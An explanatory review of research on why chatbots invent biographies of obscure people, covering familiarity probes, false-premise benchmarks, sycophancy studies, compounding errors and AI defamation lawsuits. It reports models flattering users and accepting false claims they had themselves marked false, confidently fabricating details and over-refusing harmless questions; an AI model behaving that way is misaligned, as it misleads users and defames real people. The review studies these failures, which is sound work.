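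Most of the models' answers were wrong. Each model answered five times per name, and another model graded the answers strictly. PLLuM-12B gave mostly correct answers for 25 of the 240 real names, and Qwen3-14B did so for 7. Gemma-4-12B gave mostly correct answers for 13 of the 149 names it answered about.

Gemma-4-12B's refusals don't closely follow how familiar a name is to the model. It refused 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people, depending on the profession, but only 3 per cent of questions about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal. For obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted whether the model would refuse.

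Ferrando and colleagues found a similar gap. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various players, films, cities and songs, and it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Steering with the known-name and unknown-name directions shifted these answers only a little.

The researchers also looked for signs of doubt just before the model answered, using the chat version of an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. One direction was active in text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones moderately well, scoring 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers excluded refusals from this test, so the model had answered every question in it, including those where the signal pointed to a mistake.

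A model can therefore have a usable internal signal that it lacks an answer and still give one. So a chatbot's confident biography of a stranger is not good evidence that the underlying model registered the name as known.

### Whether all refusals share one signal

Models also decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared refusals due to ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each reason, they used another model to create pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that should cause a refusal. One pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. To get a direction for each reason, they subtracted the average activity for the answerable questions from the average for the questions that should be refused.

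The directions for ignorance, harm and ambiguity are mostly separate but have a small part in common. Itai and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the layers of Qwen3-4B where steering worked best, the similarities were 0.19 between ignorance and harm, 0.16 between ignorance and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These are low but well above what random directions give, which is typically within about 0.02 of zero. If one direction governed every kind of abstention, the similarities should be close to 1.

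This small overlap still affects the model's behavior. Steering with the ignorance direction also changed how often the model abstained on ambiguous and harmful questions, and steering with the harm direction changed how often it abstained because of ambiguity or ignorance. Steering with the ambiguity direction changed abstention from ignorance but not safety refusals.

In one example, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. There is no such character, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall one. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model wrote that Trenton was a main character and credited an invented actress, Emily Lacey. A developer who weakens a model's safety refusals could therefore unintentionally make it more likely to invent facts about people.

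Researchers still disagree about how much the signals overlap. According to Itai and colleagues, Son and colleagues (2026) found that refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety share a dominant component and differ mainly in the late layers. The two groups used different questions and models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and drew their test questions from the same set of constructed pairs they used to define the directions.

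### What recognition leaves unchecked

None of these experiments tested whether the familiarity signal responds to a false claim about a person, and the signal is poorly suited to checking one. Ferrando and colleagues measured it at the last token of the name, where activity in models like these depends only on that token and the text before it. If a user asks "Did Berit Halvacre win the national chemistry prize?", the signal at her surname is the same as if the user had asked whether she won an Olympic medal. A claim that comes before the name could in principle affect the signal, but that would not mean the model had checked whether the claim is true.

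Brzezinka took his measurement at the end of the question, where a claim in the question could have affected it, but his questions contained no claims. He warns that a model can register that someone exists while having no usable facts about them.

Recognizing a famous person's name can make a model more likely to accept a false claim about them. Michael Jordan's name would be just as familiar in a question about a chemistry prize he never won, and that familiarity would help suppress the model's default refusal. To reject the claim, the model would have to separately recall something about Jordan or the prize that ruled it out.

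An unfamiliar name like Halvacre favours declining to answer, but it doesn't identify the prize as the doubtful part. A model that relies on the name alone has as much reason to decline a question about her real job as one about the invented prize. It also can't use the name to distinguish a true fact it never learned from a claim the user made up.

### The cost of a stronger signal

A developer could strengthen the unknown-name signal to stop a model from inventing biographies, but the model would then refuse more questions about people it knows. At the extreme, adding enough of the unknown-name direction in steering experiments made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer about a well-known basketball player and made Gemma-4-12B refuse questions about all 42 well-known athletes.

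Itai and colleagues separately measured how often the model refused answerable questions. In some middle layers, adding any of their three directions increased these refusals. They report that Joad and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off across a wider range of refusals, whichever direction they steered along.

Even without steering, Gemma-4-12B refused to answer 44 per cent of the time when Brzezinka's larger test asked about real people and cities. Many of those refusals were probably sensible, since the model was seldom right when it did answer. But it also refused to answer about almost a quarter of the well-known athletes, which is harder to defend.

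Brzezinka suggests using the probe outside the model, to decide whether a question should go to a web search before the model answers. A false alarm would then lead to a search instead of a refusal. But the probe is less dependable at predicting wrong answers than at spotting invented names. A method that samples five answers and measures how much their meanings differ was more consistent, scoring between 0.76 and 0.81 in all four models, where 0.5 is chance. The probe's scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.91, though the lowest is misleading because the judge usually counted Gemma-4's refusals as correct. The sampling method needs five answers before it can raise a warning, so it can't be used to decide whether to search before the model answers. The probe might well send a question about Halvacre to the web in advance, but the results may include the page that credits her with the prize.

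## Why a claim in the user's question is accepted

A chatbot can answer the question "Did Berit Halvacre win the national chemistry prize in 2011?" with "yes", "no" or "I can't confirm that". "What did Halvacre win the 2011 prize for?" presupposes that she won, and the only direct answer is a description of her work in chemistry. To reply that she may never have won it, a chatbot has to challenge the presupposition instead of answering the question directly.

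A false claim in a question is hard for a chatbot to handle because the chatbot works by continuing text. When people ask in writing what somebody won a prize for, the person usually did win it, and the text that follows usually gives a reason. A model that has learned nothing about Halvacre can still give a high probability to a reply that begins "for her work on", because the reply has to fit a question that already contains the false claim.

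Post-training can also lead a model to accept a user's false claim. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer ones that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier work finding that fine-tuning on synthetic examples can reduce sycophancy. It also cites a 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training a model to sound warm can make it agree more with users who are wrong.

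If models accept false claims mainly because they continue the text they are given, the wording of the question should matter a great deal, and base models, which have had no post-training, should accept false claims too. If the main cause is a learned tendency to agree with users, the user's evident belief should matter more than the grammar, and post-trained models should accept false claims more often than base models. Several recent experiments are relevant, though none was designed around little-known people.

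### Asking about things that don't exist

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) compared the two kinds of question using more than 60,000 invented terms and names. To make a technical term, a program replaced half the words of a real one with words from other terms, or with blends of two words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". To make the name of an event, a place or a creative work, the program joined a phrase common in real names to a rarer one, which produced "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

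The researchers then searched for each invented term in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, using four capitalization patterns, and discarded any they found. The remaining terms should refer to nothing, so any reply that supplies information about one is a hallucination, and nobody has to look up the right answer. A few may still exist, since Dolma stops in 2023 and doesn't include everything written before then.

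Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole set, and another model judged whether each reply abstained. On average, the six hallucinated on 16.2 per cent of questions that asked whether the thing existed and 33.4 per cent of those that asked what it meant. But over all the questions, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3 per cent of the time and Mistral 7B 33.9 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

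Jung and Gonen infer that models are more likely to invent things when the user's question presupposes that the subject exists. That seems right for some models. But "What does it mean?" also prompts a guess from the parts of the name, which a question about existence does not, so presupposition may not explain the whole difference. Questions about dates and places make a better comparison, since a name rarely reveals them. The table shows how often five models hallucinated on a smaller set of 1,200 invented events, works and places.

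| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fits the presupposition account best. When asked whether an invented subject existed, it rarely answered yes, but it answered four in five questions about where the subject was. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers varied much less with the type of question, and Llama 3.1 8B did better on questions about dates and places than on questions about existence. So asking "Did she win?" instead of "What did she win it for?" could make a large difference with one model and almost none with another.

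Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on "where" questions fell from 33 per cent in the smallest model to 16 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 43 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model.

The benchmark uses invented subjects, whereas Halvacre, in the example, exists but hardly anyone has written about her. Jung and Gonen checked whether invented subjects are a fair stand-in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, abstention rates on invented subjects had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare subjects and 0.32 with those on common ones, which supports using them this way. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark doesn't test invented people, because Jung and Gonen removed people's names from their seed data for privacy reasons. Models can treat people as a special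 case. For example, Gemma-4-12B refused more than half of Brzezinka's questions about real people and almost none about cities.

(The paper's counts also contain a slip. It gives 36,901 terms and 25,890 entities, which make 62,791, but states a total of 62,411. Its separate entity categories add up to 25,510, and that figure would produce the stated total, so the entity subtotal is probably the mistake.)

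A chatbot can make false claims even when it abstains. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent. For example, a chatbot might decline to confirm Halvacre's prize but then name the wrong person as the real winner.

### A small model that rarely objects

Apple lets outside developers build its language model into their apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, so an app may show its answers with no second system to catch mistakes. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) gave the model 110 questions with a false premise, such as asking about a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69.1 per cent of them, each time stating a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and abstained or challenged the premise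 in the rest.

Three other small models did much better on the same questions: Gemma 3 4B gave confident false answers 26.4 per cent of the time, Llama 3.2 3B 12.7 per cent and Ministral 3B 7.3 per cent. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Apple's model ran on a laptop and the others on a hosted service. But adding randomness to the other three models' choice of words changed their rates by at most 3.5 percentage points.

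Apple's model refused 18 per cent of harmless requests to summarise a text, but it seldom refused because of a false premise.

The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions in general and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell confident correct answers from confident wrong ones using 15 features a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Someone given an invented reason for Halvacre's prize would therefore find almost nothing in the wording to suggest it was false.

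### Whether reasoning helps

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one might hope that these steps would expose an unsupported claim in the question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false. They turned each claim into five requests that assumed more and more. For Halvacre, the series might run roughly as follows:

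- a neutral question about whether she won the prize
- a question from someone who thinks she did
- a question about the evidence that she did
- a request for an article about her win
- a demand for the same article with citations

They ran the same models with reasoning on and off, or at different levels, as of December 2025. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. With it, the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. On the most demanding requests, the failure rate was 37 to 70 per cent. (These figures include neutral replies as well as outright agreement, since the researchers counted an answer to a false claim as accurate only if it disagreed.)

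Reasoning sometimes made models more accurate on false claims but less accurate on true ones. It raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent and lowered its accuracy on true claims from 76.8 to 69.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both with reasoning.

The researchers read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57 per cent, the model expressed some uncertainty in its written reasoning. In most of those, it then introduced a small factual error while assembling support for the claim, and built on that error in later steps. In 43 per cent, the model's reasoning included only favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12 per cent of the failures, the model used evidence it had made up entirely, almost always when the user had asked for a written piece.

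Those last cases are the most relevant to biographies. A model asked to write Halvacre's life story, prize included, can't follow the request as worded without accepting the claim. The reasoning models also gave fewer neutral replies, so their wrong answers tended to be more definite.

### Pressing the point

A user who gets a doubtful reply can repeat the claim. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh led a study of this at the Rochester Institute of Technology. As he describes in Stuff, it began when he asked ChatGPT about the scene with the Hitler reference in *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but the chatbot described one. His team turned that exchange into a test, and the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the results for its 2026 meeting.

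In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) held the same conversation with 12 models about 1,000 top-rated films. They first made sure the model knew the film and asked for its favourite character and scene. Then they asked about the scene with the Hitler reference. On average, the models agreed that there was such a scene in 40.9 per cent of the films, though the researchers estimate that only 11.6 per cent mention Hitler.

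The second nudge insisted a little, saying that the user meant the scene with an explicit reference to Hitler. By then, the models had confirmed the scene in 53.3 per cent of the films. That is 12 percentage points more, or about 30 per cent in relative terms. (The paper reports the relative rise as 28.66 per cent, which doesn't quite match its own averages.)

GPT-5's acceptance rate rose from 46.1 to 67.9 per cent and that of DeepSeek's reasoning model from 58.5 to 77.3, while Claude Opus 4's rose only from 7.8 to 9.2. Claude's figures are below the estimated true rate, so it probably missed some references that are there, and its low acceptance rate may come partly from doubting true claims as well as false ones.

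The figure for the second nudge is cumulative, so it could not fall. The experiment also did not test what happens when the user asks again without insisting, so some of the rise may come from giving the model a second chance to say yes. Kumar and Chopra offer better evidence on persistence, from an existing test in which a user keeps asserting a false premise over several turns. They counted only conversations in which the model had rejected the premise at first. Five open models later accepted it in 25 to 58 per cent of these conversations.

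The Hitler question was the opening experiment. The main audit, which Dutta and colleagues call HAUNT, has three stages and covers 1,000 novels as well as films. A model first writes two true and two false statements about each film or book. It then receives the statements again without their labels and marks each as true or false, or answers "I don't know". Finally, in a conversation, a user describes the model's own false statements as favourite scenes.

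The five models that completed the audit were right 92 to 99 per cent of the time when they judged their own statements about films. In the conversations, DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted 64.6 per cent of the false scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7 per cent, GPT-5 13.3 per cent, Grok 4 11.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4 very few. Most of the scenes a model accepted were ones it had already marked as false. DeepSeek and Gemini often praised the user's choice and explained why the nonexistent scene was so memorable.

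Ignorance doesn't easily explain why chatbots accept false claims. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek scored similarly when they checked statements about films, but behaved quite differently when a user expressed fondness for false scenes. Differences in post-training seem a likely reason, although KhudaBukhsh writes that it isn't clear why some systems resist better than others. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* adds that the web chat versions may behave differently from the versions that developers use.

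GPT-5 confirmed Hitler references far more readily than it accepted its own false scenes. One of those scenes had the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* recaptured after his escape, which contradicts the film's ending, while a passing mention of Hitler would contradict nothing in particular. A model may well be more likely to accept a false claim when nothing it has learned contradicts it, though this is only a guess at the cause because the two tests differ in other ways. Halvacre's prize is much more like the passing mention of Hitler.

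### Telling the causes apart

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied the wording of false claims while keeping their content the same. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a false alternative and expressed it in 19 ways. For example, a user might state flatly that London is the capital of France, say that it might be, attribute the belief to a brother or cite a reference book. The researchers then asked the model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true capital and one about the false one, and counted it as persuaded only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. They kept only facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

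The more persuasive ways to phrase a claim included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with small children. Weak claims, reports of what someone else believes and claims phrased as questions were less persuasive than average. Presupposed claims did not differ significantly from the average in persuasiveness.

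That is weaker evidence against presupposition as a cause than it appears, because the design gave presupposition little chance to affect the answer. In one example, the user asks whether the Queen cheered because London is the capital of France, but the model only has to answer a separate yes-or-no question, so it can say no. "What did Halvacre win the prize for?" can't be answered with a no. Perhaps presupposing a claim doesn't make a model more likely to affirm it when asked directly, and models accept false claims because of the kind of answer the question requests. GPT-OSS 20B's replies about invented events are consistent with that explanation.

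Du and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which post-training has taught to follow instructions. In most cases, the base models were at least as easy to persuade. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version accepted false claims about 18 per cent more often. Models therefore accept false claims even without post-training, which can evidently make them do so more or less often. Guessing similarly starts in pre-training, and developers can then discourage or reinforce it. In this study, though, the models always had a right answer to fall back on, unlike a model that reads about Halvacre's prize.

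Who makes a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Kumar and Chopra gave models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer, attributed either to a "verified source" or to the user, who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". In one comparison of 512 questions, GPT-OSS 20B favoured the wrong answer 75 per cent of the time when it came from the source and 25 per cent when it came from the user. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B were 72 and 52 per cent. Of the eight models they tested, one responded about equally to both, and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers with either note than without one.

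The researchers then used steering to look for separate internal signals. For each model, they computed one direction from the activity produced by the source's note and another from the activity produced by the user's. These directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. But in three open models, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11.

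Removing the source direction was less selective, because it also changed how often models agreed with the user. In OLMo-3.1, it reduced that agreement by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. In GPT-OSS, it increased agreement by 8 points. The signals are therefore partly separate, to a degree that varies by model. A developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with users could easily leave its deference to sources in place.

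A model could learn this distinction in pre-training, because ordinary text contains plenty of evidence that reference works are more reliable than people who say they are pretty sure, so these results don't show that post-training created it. They do show a weakness that a user can exploit, perhaps without meaning to. The "verified source" in these tests was a line of text in the prompt. Someone who writes that the prize-giver's website lists Halvacre as the 2011 winner is supplying the same kind of line, and a chatbot that doesn't open the website has only the user's word for it.

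### What it costs to check

The easiest remedy is to ask an open question. Kumar and Chopra cite work by Dubois and colleagues (2026) in which assertions drew more sycophancy than questions, and professed certainty made it worse. A chatbot could reword the question itself, turning "What did Halvacre win the prize for?" into "Did Halvacre win the prize?" before it answers. That takes an extra step, and the model still has to answer the open question correctly.

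Another remedy is to ask the model each question several times and have it abstain when its answers disagree. When Pandey and colleagues tested this on Apple's model, confident false answers fell from 75 to 3 per cent, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43 to 83 per cent. The method works because invented details tend to change between attempts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. But the method multiplies the computing needed for every question, and the model will abstain on some questions it could have answered. It would probably help less with "Did Halvacre win the prize?", because the model might answer yes every time.

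Developers can also tell a model to look out for false presuppositions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. One adds a warning to the model's standing instructions. Others have the model first decide whether the question contains a false presupposition, or list and check each thing the question takes for granted, sometimes against documents. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false presuppositions also wrongly corrected more true ones.

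How much that matters depends on how often users' questions rest on a false claim. The researchers read 100 real questions to chatbots and found that about 13 did. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on both kinds of question and combined the scores in those proportions:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

The largest possible improvement on false-premise questions, from 1 to 5, adds 0.52 to the total, and a loss of 0.6 on ordinary questions cancels that gain. Simply answering the question scored best by this measure.

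That result is partly due to the scoring. An ordinary question earned full marks if the model did not try to correct it, whether or not the answer was right, so a model that never questions anything does well on 87 per cent of the total. The remaining 13 per cent is a rough estimate, and Wang and colleagues note that the share may be higher in medicine or law. The formula also gives an unnecessary correction the same weight as a false statement that a model lets through, though the person the statement is about might weigh them differently.

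Their test of the checking step is harder to dismiss. They gave models presuppositions one at a time and asked whether each was true. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without documents rejected 93 per cent of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33 per cent of the true ones. On simple facts from Wikidata, it rejected 92 per cent of the false and accepted 74 per cent of the true, and web search raised those figures only to 94 and 76. Smaller models were much worse. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, accepted 26 per cent of the true Wikidata facts without documents.

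Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers tend to reject whatever they can't verify. For someone like Halvacre, such a checker would correctly reject the prize, but it might also reject her job and her two papers. A web search could confirm her job by finding her employer's staff page. Confirming the papers would depend on whether the search reached a small journal.

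## How one false claim grows into a biography

A user who types "Berit Halvacre won the 2011 national chemistry prize; write her biography" has given the model one false claim and asked for a text that needs perhaps thirty more facts. If the model accepts the claim, it still has to write the rest of the biography without having learned anything about her.

Call the claim c and the details of the biography d₁, d₂ and so on, in the order they appear. The probability that the model gives to the whole biography is a product:

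P(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ | c) = P(d₁ | c) × P(d₂ | c, d₁) × … × P(dₙ | c, d₁, …, dₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a detail fits the text before it. If the model has learned a lot about the person, the details that fit best are often true. The model has learned nothing about Halvacre, so its choice of details depends only on how well they fit.

An invented example shows how this might happen. The model has to name an employer in the biography. Chemists who win national prizes tend to work at universities, so it picks a university instead of the regional water authority where she really works. It then picks polymer membranes as a research topic that suits a prize-winner at that university, and writes a jury citation praising her contributions to membrane chemistry. It sets the ceremony in the capital and has the science minister hand over the medal, because both details fit well. Her real job now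 fits the text badly, so the false prize has also made the model less likely to mention it.

If the user had mentioned that she tests drinking water, the model would probably have written a citation about a topic like water contaminants. The claim about the prize would be just as false, but more convincing to people who know her.

Some of these choices may have been close. Suppose five universities each had a probability of about 0.2. The model picks one, and the text then contains only its name, with no record that it was a guess. Later words have to fit that university just as they have to fit what the user typed. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper on learned associations between pieces of text, describes the same process as a false premise strengthening the model's associations with further false output.

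### Why the result is usually a mixture

Suppose a biography contains ten details, each with a 0.3 chance of being true, independently of the others. On average, three are true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000, and the chance that all ten are false is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. So about 97 per cent of these biographies would mix true and false details, and a reader who found one detail correct would learn little about the other nine.

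In practice, the details aren't independent. If Halvacre never won the prize, then the reason she won it, the jury's citation, the ceremony and the professorship that followed are all false too. With four such details and six others that each still have a 0.3 chance of being true, the expected number of true details falls from 3 to 1.8.

### Early work on compounding errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues named this pattern in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, flight connections and US senators that they expected models to get wrong if the models answered before working through the problem. ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer.

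Researchers asked GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, and it answered yes, naming John P. Hale. When they asked in a new conversation whether Hale had studied there, it answered no and gave Bowdoin. Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false justifications as wrong when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. The errors apparently arose because the models kept their justifications consistent with the first word of their answers.

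Telling the models to reason step by step before answering removed every error on the senator questions. It removed many errors on the other tasks, but when a reasoning step was wrong, later steps usually built on the mistake.

Halvacre's case is harder to explain as snowballing, which Zhang and colleagues define as covering errors that a model can identify when it sees them alone. A model that has learned nothing about Halvacre cannot identify the invented university as wrong, even in a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues also tested only short questions with checkable answers, and offered snowballing in longer text as a hypothesis.

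Measuring errors in longer text takes a different method, because a biography can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. The score for a biography y is the share of its facts that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)

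Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid people to check every fact against English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 per cent and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5 per cent. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80 per cent for the best-documented people to 16 per cent for the most obscure. Two-fifths of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

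Some facts earned no credit because they depended on an earlier false claim. For example, Halvacre's biography would earn no credit for correctly naming the founder of the chemistry prize, since it mentions the prize only because of a win that never happened.

A wrong middle name lowers a biography's FActScore as much as an invented crime does, while leaving facts out doesn't lower it at all. A true fact that Wikipedia omits can also count as an error. When later researchers let human checkers use the whole internet, the automatic version of FActScore agreed with the checkers on only 70 per cent of facts.

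All three systems made more errors later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggested two likely reasons: biographies open with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and early errors lead to later ones. They could not separate the two effects with their data.

### Does the first error cause the rest?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tried to separate them using GPT-4o and the same 183 people. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 per cent in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5 per cent in those of about 500. They then made the first sentence of each biography false and had the model continue from it. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

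| First sentence | Correct facts in the first sentence | In the second | In everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered to be false | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted errors made almost no difference. An incorrect fact made the next one slightly more likely to be incorrect, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect disappeared after that. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its reliable knowledge first and then runs out. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, which supports this explanation.

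This is good evidence that one error doesn't ruin a biography of someone the model knows, but it is weaker evidence about Halvacre. A prize needs more explanation than a wrong birthday, such as the reason for the award, the jury and the ceremony. GPT-4o also had plenty of other facts about Harrison Ford to write down. The reliable facts about Halvacre wouldn't fill one sentence, so both explanations predict that the rest of the page will be guesses.

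Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a stronger link between one error and the next. The experiments tested open models, mainly the Qwen3 family, and used another model with web search to check each claim. In long answers on a range of subjects, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after an unsupported one as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. About 29 per cent of that model's claims were unsupported when the previous claim was supported, which implies about 50 per cent when it was not.

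Those figures come only from answers that contained both kinds of claim, so they don't just reflect some subjects being harder than others. But some parts of a subject can also be harder than others. A model may have learned about an actor's films but not his childhood, and its errors would then cluster in the childhood paragraph without causing one another.

A second experiment deals with this better. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one being tested. Where their predictions differed sharply, he made the tested model less likely to choose the words they disagreed about most. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent. Applying the method only to the words between one false claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second false claims. So the first error seems to cause some of the later ones, at least in these models. The method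 needs a stronger model at every step, and Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what a practical version could achieve.

The paper's main finding, that bigger models are less reliable, should be read with caution. Qwen3 32B's error rate more than tripled between the start and end of its biographies, while the smallest model's hardly changed. But about 97 per cent of the smallest model's claims were already wrong at the start, so it had almost no room to get worse. Overall, the checker supported 65 per cent of Qwen3 32B's claims and 9 per cent of the smallest model's. The paper is also a preprint by one author, and no human checked the labels.

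Errors can also spread through the research a chatbot does before it writes. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined systems that run many searches and then produce a long report. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to other errors came early in the process. An early mistake about Halvacre could determine what the system searches for next.

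### Real people and invented crimes

Several people have taken legal action over false stories chatbots generated about them. In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint, the answer described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb said ChatGPT had since begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb still asked the regulator to fine OpenAI.

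Holmen's question contained no false claim, so the model produced the first falsehood as well as the rest. The true details made the false story worse, because a neighbour could easily have recognised him from them.

When the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, its answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a real radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in the US state of Georgia and lost in May 2025. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, the court held that the output had no defamatory meaning because OpenAI warns users about mistakes, and that the company had not been negligent. Riehl never published the claim, and Walters testified that it had caused him no actual damage.

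*Starbuck v. Google* is at a much earlier stage. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products accused him of sexual assault, child abuse and a shooting, among other things. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a law blog post, lists the alleged outputs, several of which fit together. One gives Starbuck an ex-wife who doesn't exist. In another, she and other women accuse him of stalking, which leads to restraining orders. In a third, a court convicts him of violating a restraining order, and a fourth calls him a danger to children because of his criminal record. It looks very much as if one detail led to the next, although the list doesn't show whether the outputs came from one conversation or many.

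On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, but she did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the alleged facts are conceivable, and Google does not contend that the outputs are true. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes her as calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". In mid-September, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) still discussed it as a live case.

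One of Starbuck's allegations relies on output from Google's own system, which he says reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he can't call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its figure. The judge let the allegation stand because it could be true. But a model might also invent a precise number like this when a user asks how many people have seen something.

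In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, made up sex-crime allegations against him. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he says they appear nowhere else, so Google could not have copied them from a web page. He also says that strangers have confronted him in shops and that he has lost clients. His claims were still unproven when the case moved to federal court in May 2026.

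### Asking again and comparing the answers

Invented details tend to vary when a model answers the same question again, and semantic entropy turns that variation into a number. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of ways to detect hallucinations, sets out the steps:

1. Ask the model the same question K times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, so "born in Bergen" and "Bergen is her birthplace" count as one answer.
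3. Divide the number of answers in each group by K to get its share, pₖ.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

H is zero when all K answers mean the same thing, and reaches its maximum, log K, when they all differ in meaning. For a biography, someone has to turn each detail into a question first, because two long texts almost never mean exactly the same thing.

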